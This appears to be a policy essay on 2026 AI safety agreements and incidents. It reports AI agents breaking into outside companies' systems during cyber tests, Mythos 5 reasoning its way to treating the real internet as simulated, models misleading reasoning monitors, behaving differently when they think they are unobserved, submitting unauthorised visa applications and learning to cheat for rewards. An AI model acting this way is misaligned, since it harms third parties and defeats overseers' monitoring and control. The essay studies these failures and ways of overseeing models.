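Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI calculates that its current system, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying the incident. Anthropic ran a similar check, with mixed results. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but a new monitor that reviews models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's biased reasoning misled the monitor as well.

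An alert also offers no protection if people dismiss it. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

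Developers can use capability tests to decide how strongly to contain a model, because a model that can break into a hardened network could do so whether or not a criminal asked it to. Under OpenAI's framework, a high rating for cyber ability triggers safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model widely inside its own business. Such triggers need clear wording. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that the company denied this and said that language in the framework was ambiguous.

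Misuse testing also created the conditions for all these break-ins, because developers removed the filters, told their models to attack, and let some work for many hours on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. A misuse standard that required more of these tests but not sealed environments could make misalignment incidents more common.

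**Incident reporting** has already helped with misaligned models. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had gone public. But someone has to recognize an incident before anyone can report it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not grasp how much this mattered. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. Victims or police may find misuse that a developer misses. But neither of the two organizations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

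A developer might also not disclose an incident if it doesn't consider the incident misalignment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google did not disclose Gemini's break-ins until the Wall Street Journal approached the company, because Google did not consider them misalignment. Google would have had less discretion if it had been required to report any unauthorized entry into someone else's system.

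Outside auditors can test a misuse filter much as a customer would use the model, by asking it dangerous questions, but to investigate misalignment they have to see what the model did inside the company. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, about 1,300 transcripts and access to staff. METR and Redwood Research (2026) sent three people to work at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment, and they reported that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreement limited them to the agents' behaviour, mostly during one week in July, so they did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

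Anthropic has since agreed to a broader investigation by METR. It is supposed to last at least eight weeks and cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees are allowed to share confidential information. Under these terms, an auditor could find problems that the company hadn't thought to ask about, unlike an auditor limited to customer-facing filters.

### When a model recognizes a test

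A model that recognizes a test of its behavior may behave well only during the test. It could also deliberately do badly on a biology test, and its developer would then add weaker safeguards than the model needed.

In the break-ins, however, the models did harm while stating that they were in a test. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was simulated. A model could therefore behave either better or worse in a test than in real use.

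Anthropic ran into this uncertainty when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. If such a model mistook a real environment for a simulation one time in ten (an invented figure) and then behaved as it did in the test, it would do harm in about 3% of similar real tasks. The rate might be zero if it never made that mistake, and would be about 30% if an instruction misled it every time, as Anthropic's did.

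The system cards that developers publish with their models show the limits of testing before release. Anthropic's cards had described milder forms of the same faults. Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic still didn't foresee how far Mythos 5 would go, because it had never run a test using a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The Mythos 5 card also gives evidence that models don't always write out everything they take into account, so a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

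Muse Spark broke into another company's systems although Meta had judged it not autonomous enough to pose a risk of loss of control. The break-in shows that a model can be below the threshold for the worst outcomes and still harm a third party, but it doesn't prove Meta's judgment wrong, because it was far short of a loss of control.

When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, it was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm if they said that no outside observer would see its answers. Misuse testers rarely face this problem because they can check whether attack code works, but misalignment testers often have to rely on a model's statements about itself or its behavior in a setting it may recognize as artificial.

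### What a doubting developer would gain

A developer that thinks misalignment is far-fetched may still run an excellent misuse programme for its customers, but if its safeguards cover only customer use, they give it little protection against its own models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the industry's strongest customer safeguards, but these did nothing to stop the break-ins because the companies had switched them off or never applied them to their tests.

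The developer would get much more by using the same tools internally. It could seal its test environments, run filters on agents' actions except when a test requires turning them off, and have people watch for alerts. Even a developer that doesn't believe in misalignment has reason to do this, since a model that breaks into a stranger's network by mistake can still lead to a lawsuit and scrutiny from lawmakers. According to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own analyses, these measures would probably have stopped or greatly limited most of the 2026 break-ins for which the companies have published details.

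That protection would be strongest against models that do what a human hacker would do, and weakest against a model that harmed its developer through ordinary-looking work. It would also depend on the barriers still working as models get better at finding flaws in them. The other defence is to change the model. Anthropic thinks extra alignment training may explain part of the improvement in its newer models, and OpenAI is training its agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. A misuse standard wouldn't require any of this training, and a developer that doubted the risk of misalignment would have less reason to do it.

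## Whether joint agreements have moved from misuse to loss of control

Since 2023, AI companies have signed or helped to write five joint texts on safety. If agreement on misuse leads to agreement on harder subjects, the later texts should cover loss of control more fully and commit the companies to more. The later texts do discuss it more plainly. But the first already mentioned one loss-of-control risk, models that copy themselves, and the text with the clearest promises on the subject has the support of the fewest large developers.

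| Company | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris declaration, November 2026 | Dumfries House principles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | Took part |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | No | Signed | Took part |
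| Amazon | Signed | Signed | No | No | Took part |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | Not named |
| xAI | No | Signed | Signed | No | Not named |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Joined later | Signed | No | Took part |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside testers, to see whether they could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons or attack computer systems. They also promised to test whether a model could copy itself and what it could do when connected to other tools. The companies set no thresholds and did not promise to hold back a model that did badly.

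Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been blunter two months earlier, when they signed a one-sentence public statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The commitments contained no similar warning.

According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, 16 companies signed a second text at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if the company couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The text let each company decide which severe risks to cover. A separate statement by governments at the summit named some, including models that help with chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight.

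The freedom to choose its own risks let Meta leave loss of control out of its first framework and still keep its promise.

The Seoul commitments are nonetheless the best evidence that a joint text changed what companies did. Before the summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks. By December 2025, about 20 companies had signed, and METR could compare frameworks from 12 of them. Some of the companies that published after the summit might have done so anyway, and xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, still had no public framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in late 2025, and it faced no penalty.

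### What the September accord covers

The accord of 29 September 2026 is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Donald Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) closely follows the accord's wording. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to hear from everyone involved and make sure problems get fixed.

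In the first half of the promise about internal controls, companies undertake to monitor their models during training and use. They must monitor "capabilities and alignment", and the text ties this duty to "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". On a wide reading, the three areas are only examples and companies must monitor alignment in general, so they should also look for models that deceive their testers. On a narrow reading, companies need to monitor alignment only in those areas. A model is then aligned around chemical threats if it won't explain how to make a nerve agent, and checking for that is an ordinary misuse test. Mascellino's paraphrase, which has "including" where Webindia123 has "around areas like", favours the wide reading. Amodei and Huang could sign with different readings in mind.

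The second half is harder to read as a rule about misuse. Companies must ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A model can do this without anyone intending harm, and the summer's break-ins clearly fall under the clause. The clause also doesn't require a view about the model's goals, so Huang, whose company sells software for confining agents, can accept it as easily as Amodei can.

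But a model can be badly misaligned without entering any system it shouldn't. It might lie to its testers or quietly spoil an experiment on a successor, using only the access its developer gave it. The accord covers such behaviour only on the wide reading of "alignment". It therefore covers hacking, the one kind of misaligned conduct that sceptics had seen happen, but leaves open whether companies must look for the kinds they doubt. People who want standards that don't depend on beliefs about misalignment should be fairly pleased with the hacking clause. The accord offers less to those who think hidden aims are the main danger, because its use of "alignment" is ambiguous.

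It is also unclear whether the monitoring clause applies during tests, when all the break-ins took place. The clause covers training and deployment, and a company would probably treat testing as part of one or the other, but it would have been easy to mention testing explicitly.

The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" by the company itself, so a weak filter that performs as designed would pass. Financial auditors can compare a company's books with accounting standards written by others, but AI companies have no equivalent standards yet, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop some. The accord therefore provides for outside checks, supposedly the deepest kind of agreement, before the companies have agreed on thresholds or on how well a safeguard must work.

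### Verdicts on the accord, and what has happened since

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, and Basu took him to be treating the job as done. Sacks was judging the signing itself, since a company can accept responsibility by signing, while Amodei was concerned with what would follow. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took a position between the two. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) wrote that the accord was "in many ways a positive step" but left questions unanswered.

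The accord set no deadlines, and more than two months later there was still little compliance to measure. On 3 December the six companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the companies' deadlines binding, but adds that nobody knows what would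 happen to a company that missed one. Without a known penalty, a company may treat the deadlines as targets.

The "critical areas" that the companies' controls must monitor also still lack a full definition, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which follows a report by the news site Semafor. That definition could decide between the wide and narrow readings of the accord. Gold (2026) reported in October, in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, that the task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", which is some sign of the wide reading. If model control becomes a critical area, companies will have to monitor more than weapons and hacking.

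The task force's first case was also about a model's own conduct. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports a State Department spokesman's statement that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned all the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of those leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but that the first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

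A government that relies on companies to police themselves needs an independent body to check whether they do. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, now called CAISSI. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (PBS News, 2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the people who test models answer to those who negotiated the accord, they may find it harder to publish results that embarrass both groups.

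### Wider words in Paris

The governments and companies that signed the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on dangerous misuse and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Such a framework is different from refusal training. The full text (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Press reports counted ten companies.

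Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use, where the accord is vague. But the commitment covers only operations "within their control". It would no longer apply once a model had copied itself onto someone else's computers, which is about when the disaster would begin. The commitment is still useful before then, because a developer that can stop a model quickly may prevent it from getting that far.

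Paris is weaker than the accord on outside checks. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing arrangements. A company that thinks the risk is negligible could decide that almost any evaluation is disproportionate. Elsewhere the signatories promise strict compliance, with independent evaluation, with standards that national authorities set or recognize, which will matter a good deal if those standards are demanding. They also agree to publish their evaluation results in a common format, leaving out sensitive findings, and to consider sharing news of serious "AI control incidents". On open-weight models, they only acknowledge that people can remove safeguards and that this matters.

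The accord is worded more narrowly than the Paris text, but it has firmer checks and includes most of the largest American developers. The Paris text includes only three of the eight companies in the table. Underdal's law predicts something like this, because the remaining parties can agree on more once the reluctant ones have stayed away.

The signatures don't match the companies' beliefs well, though, and signing a text like this is poor evidence of either conviction or effort. Google did not sign, although its safety framework covers misalignment and Hassabis often warns about it. Cohere did sign, although Stelling and colleagues had found that its framework excluded models that replicate themselves. Cohere may have changed its mind, or it may have seen that the declaration would require very little of it soon.

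### The Dumfries House principles

In September, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private talks, spent the autumn turning their discussions into ten principles, which it published on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, among others. Some news reports call these companies signatories, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, says the document has no list of signatories.

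Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces the ten headings, none of which mentions biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Two come close to loss of control: "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) takes the second to mean that people must always be in control, and quotes a passage on "potential existential risks". But accountability does not guarantee control. Thesis9 gives an example from the text, that people should be able to appeal to a human being against important decisions in areas such as health and justice, and a hospital could offer every patient such an appeal while depending on a model that nobody knew how to shut down.

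Nvidia's participation shows how little such wording requires of companies. Huang was at Dumfries House in September, the same month he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. He could take part because the principles set no tests or thresholds and create no body to check compliance. The Ditchley Foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They are less demanding than the 2023 commitments, which at least required companies to do some testing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles, but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

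### Working together on the disputed risk

Four competing developers have gone beyond declarations by taking part in an exercise with METR on the risk they disagree about. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* afterward, in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The exercise is closer to a shared outside check than anything in the five texts, although the developers took part by choice.

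The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would make such work permanent. Hassabis proposed in July that the United States create a body, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Stan reports that the authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. Those tasks apply to misaligned models as much as to criminal misuse. In late September, a few months before the planned launch, the three companies were still considering candidates for chief executive, and nobody had specified the authority's enforcement powers.

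FINRA, the brokers' body that the authority is modelled on, works largely because the law requires most American brokers to join and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its rules. Without government backing for the authority, an AI developer that disliked its rules could leave and stay in business, which a broker generally can't do. The founders don't include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia or any Chinese developer. If the authority did certify auditors, it would be choosing who inspects its own founders.

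Smaller companies have a different worry. In an article on the planned authority, The Straits Times (2026) reports that Cohere's chief executive accuses the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. He has a point, since Google could easily afford a $10 million test that could ruin a start-up. The body's founders could meet much of the objection by giving smaller developers seats on the board and requiring the most expensive tests only for the most capable models.

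### A limit on capabilities

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a much more ambitious agreement, in which companies would limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

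OpenAI has discussed the idea since at least 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that earlier in 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted coordinated action that could include slowing frontier development. In September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Altman expected companies like his would have to slow their releases until their controls caught up (Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026)).

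A limit needs a measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually came probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies might agree that no one should build a model with a perplexity below 6 on a chosen text without first demonstrating certain safeguards. They would have to use the same text and adjust for differences in how models divide text into units.

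The measure is attractive because Huang and Amodei would get the same answer from the same model. It doesn't require them to judge whether the model has aims of its own, and it doesn't depend on how the model behaves when there are signs it is being watched, at least as long as nobody has trained the model to predict badly on purpose.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because rewarding a model for completing tasks can make it much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A company at the limit could keep making its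 models more capable this way, and such rewards also taught some models to cheat.

The exchange is still unlike anything in the joint texts, because two rivals compared internal measurements and argued about how to set a threshold for a danger. Both already took that danger seriously, so the proposal would be better evidence that agreement had spread if Meta or Nvidia joined it.

### Whether a common minimum pulls leaders down

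Critics of weak agreements fear that careful companies will lower their safeguards to the agreed minimum. Anthropic is a natural test case because it received the highest score from Stelling and colleagues and is among the companies most worried about misalignment. In its early *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

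In one sense, Anthropic was a leader lowering its standards, because measures it had once treated as its own duty became things that everyone ought to do together. The accord can't have caused this change, which came seven months earlier. The Seoul commitments didn't set a common lower standard for Anthropic to adopt either, because they let every company set its own thresholds. Anthropic was responding to the lack of a demanding minimum, because without one it would have borne the disadvantages of a pause while its competitors carried on.

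Suppose Anthropic would make a filter withstand 40 hours of expert attack if it were acting alone, and 100 hours if all its rivals did the same. A common minimum of 60 hours would raise Anthropic's standard, while a minimum of 20 hours would not directly affect it. The 20-hour minimum would lower Anthropic's standard only if something else changed, for example if customers and courts stopped asking how careful the company was and asked only whether it complied.

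There is little sign so far that the accord has lowered the developers' ambitions. In the two months after it, Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the wider Paris text and then discussed limits that go far beyond either agreement. The contrary evidence is about what Anthropic asks of others, because the draft bill that became public in October was much weaker than its June proposal. Anthropic may have lowered its ambitions for the law because of the accord, or because Congress had just failed to pass anything stronger.

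Anthropic's written division between what it will do alone and what it thinks everyone should do also helps in estimating what Downs and colleagues call the depth of an agreement. The gap between the two is a rough estimate of how much a common standard could add at the most cautious company. It is probably too high, because a recommendation imposes no burden until somebody accepts it.

### Why loss of control came in

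Supporters of starting with misuse hope that cooperation on it builds the trust needed for harder subjects, and some of the record fits that hope. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the founders of the standards authority, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had agreed in 2025 to share information about weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The Paris declaration explicitly builds on the Seoul commitments. The METR exercise came before the summer's break-ins, so the break-ins can't explain it.

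The list of signatories fits less well with the idea that trust within the forum produced the September accord. Two of the forum's six members, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign, while two non-members, xAI and Nvidia, did. A White House invitation probably influenced companies more than years of exchanging jailbreaks.

The break-ins explain the accord's wording much better. Its clause about models that access systems in unintended ways describes what had just happened at four developers. Three of them signed the accord, and Mascellino connects their disclosures with the clause. Developers could recognize that these incidents had happened without accepting a forecast. But the incidents can't explain why Microsoft and Meta had already added loss of control to their frameworks by April. California's law is a more likely cause of those changes.

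The accord itself is harder to attribute to legal pressure. The Senate was deadlocked and Trump opposed new legislation, so the companies faced no immediate rule. They may have been trying to prevent future ones. The standards authority, too, took its present form only after plans for federal oversight failed.

The break-ins therefore seem to be the main reason the September text covers misaligned conduct, and the law the main reason the companies' own frameworks cover loss of control. Earlier cooperation on misuse supplied contacts and some methods, but there is little evidence that it changed anyone's mind. These causes may become even harder to separate. LaCasse expects a new debate on AI safety in the new Democratic-led Congress, which meets in January 2027, when the companies are also supposed to have their minimum standards in place.
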